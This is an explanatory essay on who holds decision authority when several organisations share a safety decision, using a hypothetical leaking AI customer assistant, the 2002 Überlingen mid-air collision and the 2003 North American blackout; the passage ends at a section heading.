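# Who decides when several organisations share responsibility for a safety decision

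## How a safety decision can end up with no one in charge of it

Organisations share responsibility for a safety decision when two or more of them each have duties that bear on it. Often, one company designs a technical system, another runs it and an outside firm inspects it, and all three have duties that bear on whether to start it, when to stop it and whom to warn. Airlines, electricity companies, oil drillers and space agencies have dealt with this for decades, and companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too. Shared responsibility becomes dangerous when none of the organisations has decision authority, which is the recognised right to make the decision and have the others act on it.

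Suppose a telephone company wants an automated assistant for its customers. Company A trains a language model, a system that produces text in reply to text. A is the developer, the organisation that trains an AI model. Company B runs the model on its cloud and sells access to it. B is the platform provider, which hosts a model or makes it available to others. Company C, the telephone company, connects the model to its customer accounts and puts the assistant on its website. C is the deployer, which uses an AI system in its own work or product. Company D tests the model for A. D is an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a model for a developer or a government. Usage of these terms varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) keeps "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model to a particular purpose and calls the organisation that then works with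 it the "user". The EU AI Act has its own set of labels.

Someone had to decide whether to release the assistant. Suppose that three months after launch, a few customers find that phrasing a question a certain way makes the assistant read out other people's account details. Someone must now decide whether to restrict or suspend it, when to resume service, and whom to notify. The four companies have different information and different means of acting.

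| Company | What it can see | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Training data, test results, known weaknesses of the model | Retrain the model, or withdraw a version from all its customers |
| B, platform provider | Traffic, and which accounts call the model | Cut off one account, or switch the model off on its cloud |
| C, deployer | Customers' complaints, its own database and settings | Disconnect the database, turn the assistant off, write to customers |
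| D, evaluator | Its own results, on the version that A supplied | Report to A, and retest if A gives it access |

C sees the leak first but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its own software. A could probably tell, but it does not know that C connected the model to live accounts. B could stop the assistant within minutes, but the leak looks like ordinary traffic to B. Reed and colleagues describe the same split in general terms. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how others will use them, while the organisations that understand the use best may never hear of weaknesses found earlier in the chain. The ability to notify people is also split, since only C can reach the affected customers and B has the list of other businesses whose assistants may have the same flaw.

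### Responsibility, authority, capability and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean four things: having a duty (responsibility), having the right to decide (authority), being able to carry the decision out (capability), and having to pay afterwards (liability). Each can easily fall to a different company. D has a responsibility because its contract obliges it to report any serious weakness it finds. A has the authority because, in its agreement with B, it kept the right to decide when to withdraw the model. B has the capability because only its engineers can switch the servers off. C has the liability because it compensates the customers. If D's report arrives on a Friday evening and nobody at A answers the telephone, B's engineers can switch the servers off but have no right to, and C may not know that there is anything to decide.

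*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes mismatches of this kind in ordinary contracts for AI services. Its clearest example comes from European data protection law, which distinguishes a controller, who is in charge of how an organisation handles personal data, from a processor, who acts only on the controller's instructions. A business that buys an AI service is probably the controller, and so the dominant party in law. Yet the seller owns and runs the technology, and typically offers take-it-or-leave-it terms to a customer that may be a small firm with no AI expertise and no way to see how the system works. Sellers also reserve the right to change, withdraw or cancel a service at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens when it is used. The seller therefore has the right and the means to stop the service,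 but the customer has much of the legal duty.

A right to withdraw a service is also weaker than a duty to withdraw it when it becomes dangerous. Courts can correct some of this. As Cobbe and colleagues note, the Court of Justice of the European Union has consistently held that actual control matters more than what a contract says about it. But someone has to bring a case or open an investigation first, which doesn't help an engineer who must decide tonight whether to cut off a customer.

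### Gap, overlap and mutual veto

A safety decision can end up with no one in charge of it even when every company has competent staff and good intentions. There may be a gap, where each party thinks another one decides; an overlap, where two parties give conflicting orders; or a mutual veto, where each party can block the others and they fail to agree.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's account of accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) closely fits the gap and the overlap. She treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. She calls any person or machine that steers a process a controller. A controller works from a model of the process's current state and corrects that model through feedback. When several controllers are involved, their models must agree with one another as well as with the facts. Following the researcher Leplat, Leveson expects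 trouble in boundary areas, where two controllers run neighbouring processes, and in overlap areas, where both act on the same process.

Her example of a boundary is the one between the blast furnace and transport departments of an iron and steel plant, where accidents were frequent. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. She tells a similar story about a Milstar satellite, which was lost because the launch vehicle's software ran on erroneous inputs from a load tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, since each group involved in testing had assumed that another group was doing so.

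Leveson also reports Faverge's suggestion that such trouble grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. Two departments of a steelworks have a common manager at some level, but companies A, B, C and D do not. Escalation, which means passing an unresolved disagreement to a more senior person or body, therefore stops at the top of each company unless their contracts provide another person or body to take the disagreement to.

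Gaps can arise from avoidance as well as confusion. *The Decline of Collective Responsibility in American Politics* (1980), a working paper on the fragmented powers of the US government, describes a continual temptation for officials to "pass the buck", leaving a hard decision alone in the hope that somebody else will bear the consequences. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming everyone collectively, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they could have done otherwise.

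Thompson asks who is to blame after an event, which is a separate question from who may decide during it. His later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), connects the two questions and extends his argument to large organisations. In it he rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse clears one person, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. An engineer at B who leaves the leaking assistant running, assuming A will deal with it, is using a version of the same excuse for inaction. Thompson also observes that the people in an organisation who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. The table above shows the same problem spread over four firms.

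His remedy is to name particular people in advance as overseers, with a duty to watch how the organisation is arranged and to change it or recommend changes. They should be independent and well informed, but he concedes that these demands conflict, because people who know an organisation well tend to have learned about it from friends inside it. He also admits the irony of addressing a problem caused by too many people being involved by adding more, though with more precise duties. So he does not object to dividing the work. An evaluator that the developer cannot overrule is valuable because of that independence, provided everyone knows what happens when it objects.

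In an overlap, unlike a gap, more than one organisation tries to make the decision. Suppose A asks C to keep the assistant running for one more hour so that engineers can record how the leak occurs, while B's security team orders C to shut it down at once. C has a contract with both but no tie-breaking rule, which would set in advance whose decision stands, or what happens, when the parties disagree.

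Leveson illustrates the danger of overlaps with a study of the steel industry, in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where two groups worked together, although such areas made up only a small percentage of the total. The figure shows where the incidents occurred but not why, and work that needs two crews at once may be more hazardous for reasons unrelated to who gives the orders.

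In one of Leveson's cases, the pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore disconnected his flight director, a guidance aid, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. With both disconnected, the automatic throttle would have controlled the airspeed. The copilot's was still on, so the aircraft entered a different descent mode, which eventually contributed to its crash short of the runway. Neither man contradicted the other aloud. Leveson also lists as an overlap the case in which US fighters accidentally shot down US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. An aircraft surveillance officer thought that she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of it thought that she was tracking aircraft there as well. Their overlapping responsibilities left a gap, so the categories are not sharply separate in practice.

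A mutual veto can arise without any confusion. A veto is one party's power to prevent an action that the others want. Suppose C has suspended the assistant and everyone wants it back. A will not approve its return until D has retested the model. D needs to see what the customers typed, but C's lawyers refuse to release it. B will not restore the service until A certifies the fix. The assistant stays off even though each condition is reasonable.

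If the contract instead required A, B and C to consent before the assistant could be suspended, the same stubbornness would keep a leaking assistant on. The two contracts differ in their default, which is what happens if the parties don't decide in time. Each added veto makes change less likely, for better or worse, so the default matters more as vetoes are added. One way round the problem is to separate stop authority, the power to halt an activity already under way, from the power to start or resume it. If C alone may stop the assistant and all three must agree to restart it, a deadlock leaves the assistant off. The drawback is that C will sometimes stop an assistant that was working properly.

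### Why AI supply chains are prone to this

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "algorithmic supply chain" for several organisations, joined by flows of data, that together produce, deploy and use an AI system. Their central idea is the accountability horizon, the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along its own chain. An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but often no one further along. Even within the horizon, its knowledge is partial, since sellers do not know all the uses of their models and buyers seldom learn how the models were trained and tested. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no one knows or controls enough of both production and use to assess the risks reliably, and that typically no one is in overall control. A review of their paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship,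 notes that this is awkward for lawmakers because most proposed rules assume that some party has the power to control the system.

The chain can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a service that detects a face in a video and may pass the image to a second company's service, which identifies the person. The result may then trigger an alert in a third system. It may not be fully clear until afterwards who took part, and parties that do not know of each other can hardly agree in advance on who decides.

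Large cloud companies have power over their customers, but this does not always put them in charge of a safety decision. Cobbe and colleagues stress how unequal these relationships are. A customer may depend on its provider for a critical part of its business, while the provider barely notices the loss of one customer. B can therefore impose its will on C. But B can have the power to switch off the service without knowing that C's assistant is leaking, or whether a sudden shutdown would cut off customers who need help. This power settles a dispute once it has started, but it helps much less when B does not know that a decision is needed.

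AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision, bring the horizon closer still. Reed and colleagues explain why the organisation that has to manage a risk may never learn of it. The company that created the risk may keep it confidential for commercial reasons or may not have noticed it, or the risk may arise only when components from different companies interact. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, say that agents widen the differences in what model makers, system builders and deployers know, but conclude that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately address fragmented responsibility. Their conclusion seems right for decisions made under time pressure. Even if A had sent C a perfect account of the model's weaknesses, the two could still disagree about whether to suspend the assistant.

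Cobbe and colleagues' analysis is legal and conceptual, and it leaves open how long and tangled real chains are. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have begun to measure this in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 makers of large models, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract every relationship between organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents. After filtering, the map contains 4,520 organisations and other actors, with 37,472 links. In one entry, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud, a real example of the chain from A through B to C. In another, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its own clients' applications need a larger one, which adds a further step.

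Cen and colleagues find 924 organisations within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 within two steps downstream of OpenAI, counting supply relationships of all kinds but only established ones. Cobbe and colleagues think an organisation can see about two steps at most, so even a developer that could see that far would have hundreds of organisations to keep track of. The figures are rough because the search favours organisations around the large model makers and about four in five links rest on a single document. However, when Cen's team checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field and only one was demonstrably wrong.

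A more serious limit for this question is that public documents leave out private deals. The map records who supplies, funds, owns, tests or regulates whom, but it has no category for who may order a service to stop. If companies have decided that at all, they have usually done so in contracts that outsiders cannot read.

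## The Überlingen collision of 2002: two valid instructions and no rule of precedence

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided almost 35,000 feet above the area near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev TU154M was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 of the freight company DHL was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with only two pilots aboard. Half a minute before the collision, the Tupolev's crew had one instruction to descend and another to climb, both from sources they had good reason to obey. This was the kind of overlap described above, but those involved had only seconds to resolve it.

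### The controller and the device

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by tracking them on radar and radioing instructions, which crews must in principle obey. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for the airspace around Überlingen under an agreement between the German and Swiss services.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard device that works independently of the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with the aircraft's height, and calculates how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet the device gives a first warning, "traffic, traffic", 48 seconds before that point. The crew should then look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At 35 seconds the device issues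 a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the devices coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots should react within five seconds, without asking the controller, and tell him afterwards.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), describes TCAS as a "last line of defence", for use when separation by the controller has failed. In 2002 TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground, so a controller learned of one only if a pilot reported it by radio.

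### The last minute

Two controllers were on night duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, a habit that management had tolerated for years. The other was working at two adjacent workstations. He was handling a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen and tried seven times to telephone the airport over a faulty backup line. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his radar screen. The Tupolev and the Boeing were both flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles. The BFU calculated that the controller needed to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 (UTC) to keep the prescribed distance between the two aircraft. He gave the order exactly a minute later.

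TCAS sounded its first warning in both cockpits at 21:34:42. At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet, and to hurry, because of crossing traffic. His message took almost eight seconds, and before it ended the instructor in the right-hand seat, who was in command, ordered the descent. At 21:34:56, just as the pilot flying pushed the control column forward, the Tupolev's TCAS sounded "climb, climb" and the Boeing's sounded "descend, descend".

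The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot, who sat behind the pilots and had no assigned function on this flight, pointed out that the device's instruction was to climb. "He is guiding us down," the instructor replied, meaning the controller. "Descend?" asked the copilot. At 21:35:03 the controller, who had heard no acknowledgement, repeated his order, which ended the discussion. He then told the crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, ahead and to the right, but it was on the left and already below that height.

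The controller thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", which he did not hear. Five seconds later the Tupolev's TCAS sounded "increase climb", and the copilot repeated it aloud. Both aircraft were now descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height. They collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Switzerland, in a dissenting statement that the BFU appended to its report, cited a simulation in which the initial TCAS advisories kept the aircraft a safe vertical distance apart as long as both crews obeyed them accurately. If both crews had ignored TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and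 crossed at least 1,000 feet above the Tupolev, the vertical separation required in that airspace.

### What the crews' manuals and the rules told them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for aviation, had published several texts on TCAS by July 2002. National authorities, the manufacturer and the two airlines had added their own. The BFU found these texts incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident.

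| Text in force in July 2002 | What a pilot could take from it | Which instruction it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2, rules of the air | Take the action that will best avert a collision, which may include following an advisory | Neither |
| ICAO procedures for aircraft operations | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict | Neither |
| ICAO Annex 10, a mainly technical text | Avoid manoeuvring against an advisory | The device |
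| Manufacturer's guide to TCAS | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but the pilot must follow an advisory that is inconsistent with a clearance, except in an emergency | Each, in different passages |
| Tupolev flight manual | Obeying controllers is among the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS is additional, but manoeuvring against an advisory is prohibited | Each, in different passages |
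| DHL operations manual | Never manoeuvre against an advisory, and disregard one only if the other aircraft is in sight and clearly no threat | The device |
| Leaflet of the Joint Aviation Authorities, a European regulators' body | If a controller's instruction and an advisory conflict, follow the advisory | The device, expressly |

Four years before the collision, the leaflet had specified which instruction a crew in the Tupolev's position should follow. It had no legal force for either aircraft, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where DHL had registered the Boeing, belonged to the organisation. German rules applied because the aircraft were over Germany. The German aeronautical handbook advised pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, but a separate air traffic order described the device's advisories as "recommendations".

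The instructor on the Tupolev could defend his decision to obey the controller from his own manual, which listed controllers' orders among the main safeguards and treated TCAS as an extra. He had also begun to carry out the order before the advisory came, and the controller then repeated it more urgently. The BFU found his decision understandable from his position. The possible reasons it gave included his high expectations of controllers and his not knowing that the other crew would receive the opposite advisory. It also assumed that he would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Without a clear rule of precedence, he probably followed the controller's order because it came seven seconds before the advisory.

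Russia went further in its own dissent, arguing that the crew could not have climbed because they were already at 35,500 feet when the controller told them of traffic above them. That helps to explain the crew's actions in the last 20 seconds. But they had received the advisory to climb some 16 seconds before the controller gave this information, when the Tupolev had only begun to leave 36,000 feet. The manual that ranked the controller so highly also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory, so the FAA's summary, that both crews were following procedures as they had been trained to, is generous to the Tupolev's crew.

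The Boeing crew's actions were easier to defend, because they did what their manual required and the BFU found that they had reacted correctly. They reported the advisory by radio 23 seconds after receiving it. The BFU considered this late, though the copilot was away from his seat at first and the frequency was then busy. Russia objected that the Boeing's crew were on the same frequency as the Tupolev, heard the controller tell it to descend and so had a real chance to avoid it. To do so, they would have had to work out, during an emergency descent, that the other crew was going against its own TCAS advisory. Neither crew had practised such a conflict, because DHL's simulator exercises left it out and the Tupolev's crew had received no simulator training on TCAS.

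### The centre that saw the conflict

Controllers at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe saw the danger before the Zurich controller did. Their conflict warning sounded at 21:33:24, two minutes before the collision and 25 seconds before the last moment when an order from Zurich for a normal descent would have been enough. A Karlsruhe controller alerted his supervisor and tried to reach Zurich on the direct line. From 21:33:36 Karlsruhe made eleven attempts, some with a priority button, and heard an engaged tone at first and a ringing tone later. Zurich's main telephone system, which had been off for maintenance, started working again at 21:34:37, but nobody told the Zurich controller. The system recorded three of the calls from Karlsruhe, and he answered none of them.

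Karlsruhe could also transmit on the international emergency frequency. Its controllers did not consider broadcasting a general warning, because their regulations required them to coordinate any action outside their own area with the controller responsible for it, and they could not reach him. The BFU defended them, arguing that a broadcast would have broken the regulations and confused everyone involved. It added that a broadcast very probably would not have prevented the collision, since its investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening on that frequency.

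The objection about confusion is reasonable, since one badly timed instruction contributed to the collision. Requiring coordination keeps two controllers from directing the same aircraft. But Karlsruhe's controllers, who had the warning and a radio, had no authority to contact the aircraft, and the regulations seem to have contained no default for when the responsible controller did not answer.

### The near-collision in Japan

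Controllers and TCAS had contradicted each other before. On 31 January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying 677 people in total, nearly collided over Japan. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, describes the circumstances as nearly identical to those at Überlingen. Both TCAS units had issued proper advisories. He adds that US regulations at the time clearly gave TCAS precedence over the controller, whereas ICAO's did not address the question.

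They still contained no rule of precedence seventeen months later. Part of the reason may be that ICAO had already warned pilots, in Annex 10, against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. A crew that did so could therefore appear to have made a mistake rather than to have lacked a rule.

### The order of precedence

On 1 October 2002, three months after the accident and before its investigation had ended, the BFU issued recommendation 18/2002, which asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when a controller's instruction conflicts with them. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists it first among 19 recommendations. ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003. OPSGROUP's *TCAS Trouble*, a guide for flight crews, states the resulting rule that a TCAS advisory takes precedence over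 a conflicting instruction from a controller.

Controllers have a matching duty, which was in ICAO's air traffic procedures before the accident. When a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path but may still pass on information about other traffic. While the aircraft is off its assigned path because of the advisory, the controller is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. That responsibility returns once the controller has acknowledged the crew's report that they are back on their clearance, or once the crew have accepted a new one. The pilots' duties listed by IATA, the airlines' international association, include notifying the controller immediately and returning to the assigned height once the device announces that the conflict is over.

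Authority to decide thus moves from the controller to the cockpit and back at fairly definite moments. The weak point is the crew's radio report to the controller. At Überlingen the controller did not hear the Boeing's report, which came 13 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's crew had no manoeuvre to report because they were not following their advisory. The controller therefore had no way of knowing that he should stop giving orders. In May 2004 the BFU recommended that TCAS transmit its advisories to controllers automatically, as Johnson records. It also asked for clearer instructions to pilots, better training and a rewording of the manufacturer's guide.

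### Why the device comes first, and where that can fail

TCAS recalculates the danger every second. The Zurich controller's radar picture changed every 12 seconds, and he took nearly eight seconds to speak a single order. An advisory leaves a crew about 35 seconds to act, so stopping to ask the controller which instruction is right uses up much of the time in which either would work. Under a fixed order of precedence, the crew need only recognise the advisory to know which instruction to follow, whatever they think of the controller's judgement.

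The device also directs both aircraft at once and is designed to give them compatible instructions. The controller spoke only to the Tupolev, and his order was safe only as long as the Boeing held its altitude. Neither he nor the Tupolev's crew knew that the Boeing had an instruction to descend.

Pilots have long claimed the final decision aboard their own aircraft, and ICAO's older texts protected that claim. The BFU accepted the principle but answered that, once an advisory has sounded, a pilot has no better basis for a decision than the advisory. This is hard to dispute at night. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision. But the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, and the BFU calculated that neither crew could judge the danger by eye until the last few seconds.

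The order of precedence protects people only if both crews follow it. TCAS can reverse its advisories when one crew flies the wrong way, but the version aboard both aircraft had strict conditions for doing so, to prevent repeated reversals. One condition was that the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost level with each other, and TCAS issued no reversal. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and the Tupolev manual ranked ground proximity warnings above TCAS advisories.

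### Whether pilots follow it

In a study for EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) concluded from radar recordings of core European airspace that crews often fly advisories incorrectly. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's article on a study of nine million flight hours, classifies only 38 percent of advisories as followed. In 58 percent of cases, the crew did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the controllers' international federation, gives the share flown in the opposite direction as 34 percent. Compliance improved markedly 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

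The aviation news service FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain "climb" and "descend" advisories, the kind first issued at Überlingen, never exceeded 30 percent, however long the advisory lasted. Reactions in the opposite direction reached 22 percent.

These figures do not show how often pilots still follow the controller instead of the advisory. The study covered advisories whether or not a controller had given an instruction, and it did not examine the pilots' reasons. About half the pilots who received a "climb" or "descend" advisory failed to reach the required vertical speed, which is a different fault from choosing the wrong instruction. EUROCONTROL described the study as "not well placed" to determine whether incorrect responses had made flying less safe.

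In EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* survey, 3,800 pilots in 95 countries reported that crews did not follow 15 percent of advisories and flew 6 percent in the opposite direction. These shares are far below the radar figures, perhaps because a pilot who climbs too gently still thinks he is complying. The main reason for not following an advisory, in 45 percent of cases, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. OPSGROUP mentions another reason, the fear that a heavy aircraft near its maximum height cannot manage a climb, and advises that a weak response is much safer than an opposite one. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots react better in real events if their instructors do not warn them during training that an advisory is coming.

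The amendment removed the contradiction between the texts, but the available figures cannot show whether it would determine what crews do in a case like Überlingen today. They show that many crews fail to carry out an advisory properly even when they may have no conflicting order.

Airbus has responded by letting the autopilot on its A380 and A350 jets fly the advised climb or descent without any action by the pilot, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist*. The company did this partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. It also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

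An autopilot that flies TCAS advisories would have made the exchange in the Tupolev's cockpit unnecessary, provided the crew left it engaged. But it controls only its own aircraft. The *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* recorded an average of 50 aircraft a day over Europe with TCAS set to give warnings but no advisories. If one of them meets an Airbus that flies its advisory perfectly, only the Airbus receives an instruction to manoeuvre.

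## The North American blackout of 2003: giving a coordinator power over separate companies

On 14 August 2003, operators at four organisations telephoned one another for an hour and a half about a weakening power grid in Ohio, but none of them ordered the step that could have contained the failure. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failure spread through parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the affected area had about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of electricity demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

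### One machine with many operators

A large power grid behaves like a single machine, although hundreds of companies own and run its parts. Generators must produce electricity at the instant customers use it. The current divides itself among all the available lines, and operators cannot route it the way a telephone network routes a call. When a line fails, its load moves at once to the remaining lines, including those of other companies. The extra current heats those lines and makes them sag. If a line touches a tree or carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it as well. A fault in one company's system can become a regional failure within minutes, and the last stages can take only seconds.

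The industry's main safeguard is the N-1 criterion, which requires operators to run the grid so that it would survive the sudden loss of its most important line or generator. After any loss, they have at most 30 minutes to get the grid back to a state where it could survive the next one. A grid can therefore violate the criterion while every customer still has power.

In 2003 North America had about 140 control areas. Each area's operator balanced generation and demand in its territory and had primary responsibility for reliability. Above them were 18 reliability coordinators, organisations that watched a wider region and coordinated the response to emergencies in one or more control areas. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body founded after a blackout in 1965, wrote the operating rules, but it relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get companies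 to follow them.

FirstEnergy ran the control area in northern Ohio, which included Cleveland and Akron. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the one to its south. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 control areas. AEP's was PJM, which oversaw nine. The boundary between the two coordinators therefore ran between FirstEnergy and AEP, and an important power line, Star–South Canton, crossed it.

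### The afternoon of 14 August

At 12:15, MISO lost most of its ability to foresee trouble. Its state estimator, a program that turns thousands of measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, had the wrong status for one line and gave unusable results. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to correct this, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. A line in PJM's territory then failed at 14:02, and MISO had no automatic feed to update the estimator. The estimator, and the program that used its results to test the effects of a further failure, were effectively out of service until 16:04.

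FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. The company's computers kept sending accurate data to MISO and AEP, but its own operators took the absence of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. Its computer staff were trying to restart failed servers and did not tell the control room.

At 15:05 FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line touched an overgrown tree and failed while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. No other line was overloaded, but the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to meet it again. FirstEnergy did not know the line was out. MISO received a signal that circuit breakers had opened, but its software did not link the signal to the loss of a line, and MISO discovered the failure only when it reviewed its logs that evening. Two more major lines failed after touching trees, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32 and Star–South Canton at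 15:41.

The Task Force reconstructed the telephone calls between the control rooms from transcripts and recordings.

| Time | Call | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP to FirstEnergy | Star–South Canton has disconnected and reconnected itself | FirstEnergy had seen nothing at its end |
| 15:19 | AEP to FirstEnergy | Equipment on site confirms it | FirstEnergy had no alarm and so saw no problem |
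| 15:35 | AEP to PJM | Star–South Canton needs 350 MW of relief | They were still discussing it when the line failed |
| 15:36 | MISO to FirstEnergy | Losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line | Hanna–Juniper had failed four minutes earlier |
| 15:45 | AEP to FirstEnergy | More lines are overloaded | FirstEnergy recognised that Star–South Canton was out |
| 15:48 | PJM to MISO | Star–South Canton is out | Their readings for the Sammis–Star line did not match |
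| 15:56 | PJM to FirstEnergy | Sammis–Star is above its emergency limit | FirstEnergy could not confirm it and thought AEP had the problem |

FirstEnergy's operators also heard from customers, field staff and the Perry nuclear plant, which called three times. At about 15:45 a shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the company never declared an emergency. The Sammis–Star line disconnected at 16:05:57, an hour after the first line failed, and the collapse then spread beyond Ohio.

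In practice, MISO's main task was to relieve congestion on the lines and to help when a company asked. AEP and PJM were trying to use the standard procedure for congestion, which cancels scheduled electricity sales to reduce the load on a line. The procedure takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and it would have done little here anyway because the overloaded line was mostly carrying power to FirstEnergy's own customers. By 15:50 AEP and PJM were talking as if they had an emergency, but they found no practical way to relieve lines on the other side of the boundary.

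MISO and PJM had no joint procedure setting out when or how to act if either saw a breach of safety limits in the other's area caused by a failure near their common boundary. NERC classed this omission as a violation of its policy, although the policy was so vague that investigators could not identify exactly which requirement the two had broken. The omission left a gap in authority at the boundary, where the two coordinators most needed to work together. PJM had seen the danger to the Sammis–Star line, but FirstEnergy had the power to relieve it and did not believe it had a problem.

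### Whether MISO had the right to give the order

MISO's authority over FirstEnergy was doubtful. The Task Force concluded that MISO lacked the authority NERC's policy required a coordinator to have, because FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission line owners. But the Task Force also found that MISO should have issued directives to FirstEnergy anyway, and stated elsewhere that MISO's dispatchers had the authority and responsibility to disconnect customers in an emergency.

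Distinguishing authority under an industry policy from authority that another company has to respect makes these findings easier to reconcile. Under NERC's policy, MISO was supposed to act. But NERC could not enforce its policies, and no contract obliged FirstEnergy to obey MISO. MISO would have had to persuade FirstEnergy's operators to follow a directive, and they had already dismissed two accurate reports from AEP.

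Regulators knew before the blackout that MISO had less authority over its members than PJM had over its own. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, asked NERC whether the arrangement would be reliable before approving it. NERC provisionally said it would. It audited both coordinators' plans in late 2002, and some of the auditors' recommendations were still outstanding when the blackout happened.

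A clear right to command would probably not have been enough. MISO did not get a usable picture of FirstEnergy's grid until 15:41, less than 25 minutes before the Sammis–Star line failed. Its staff, like FirstEnergy's, had little training for this kind of emergency.

### The customers whom nobody disconnected

Load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid, could have contained the failure. The Task Force calculated from computer models that cutting between 500 and 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, though it might not have saved Star–South Canton, which was already touching a tree. By the time Sammis–Star failed, 1,500 MW would have been needed.

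That was more than a fifth of the demand in the Cleveland–Akron area at 15:05, and about 2.4 percent of the demand in the region that later went dark. Operators would have had to cut power to a large number of people on a hot afternoon, before the blackout had begun. Even with 1,500 MW disconnected, Sammis–Star would still have carried 101 percent of its rated load, and the voltage at its Star end would have been less than one percentage point above the safe minimum. With so little margin, the conclusion that the disconnection would have averted the blackout depends heavily on the model, though the investigators had checked it closely against measured flows.

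If MISO had ordered FirstEnergy to shed 1,500 MW within ten minutes, the company could not have done it. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding, and staff could disconnect only a few areas by remote control. The company had written its load-shedding plan for shortages of electricity, when it could send crews out to switch districts off in turn.

In February 2004 NERC required FirstEnergy to develop this load-shedding capability and to use it on the order of either MISO or its own operator, without the other's consent. The Task Force recommended that any change to the amount of load to be shed require MISO's approval. It also asked lawmakers to protect operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines. An operator who cuts power to Cleveland can be blamed immediately, and nobody can show the larger blackout that the cut prevented.

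### From peer pressure to law

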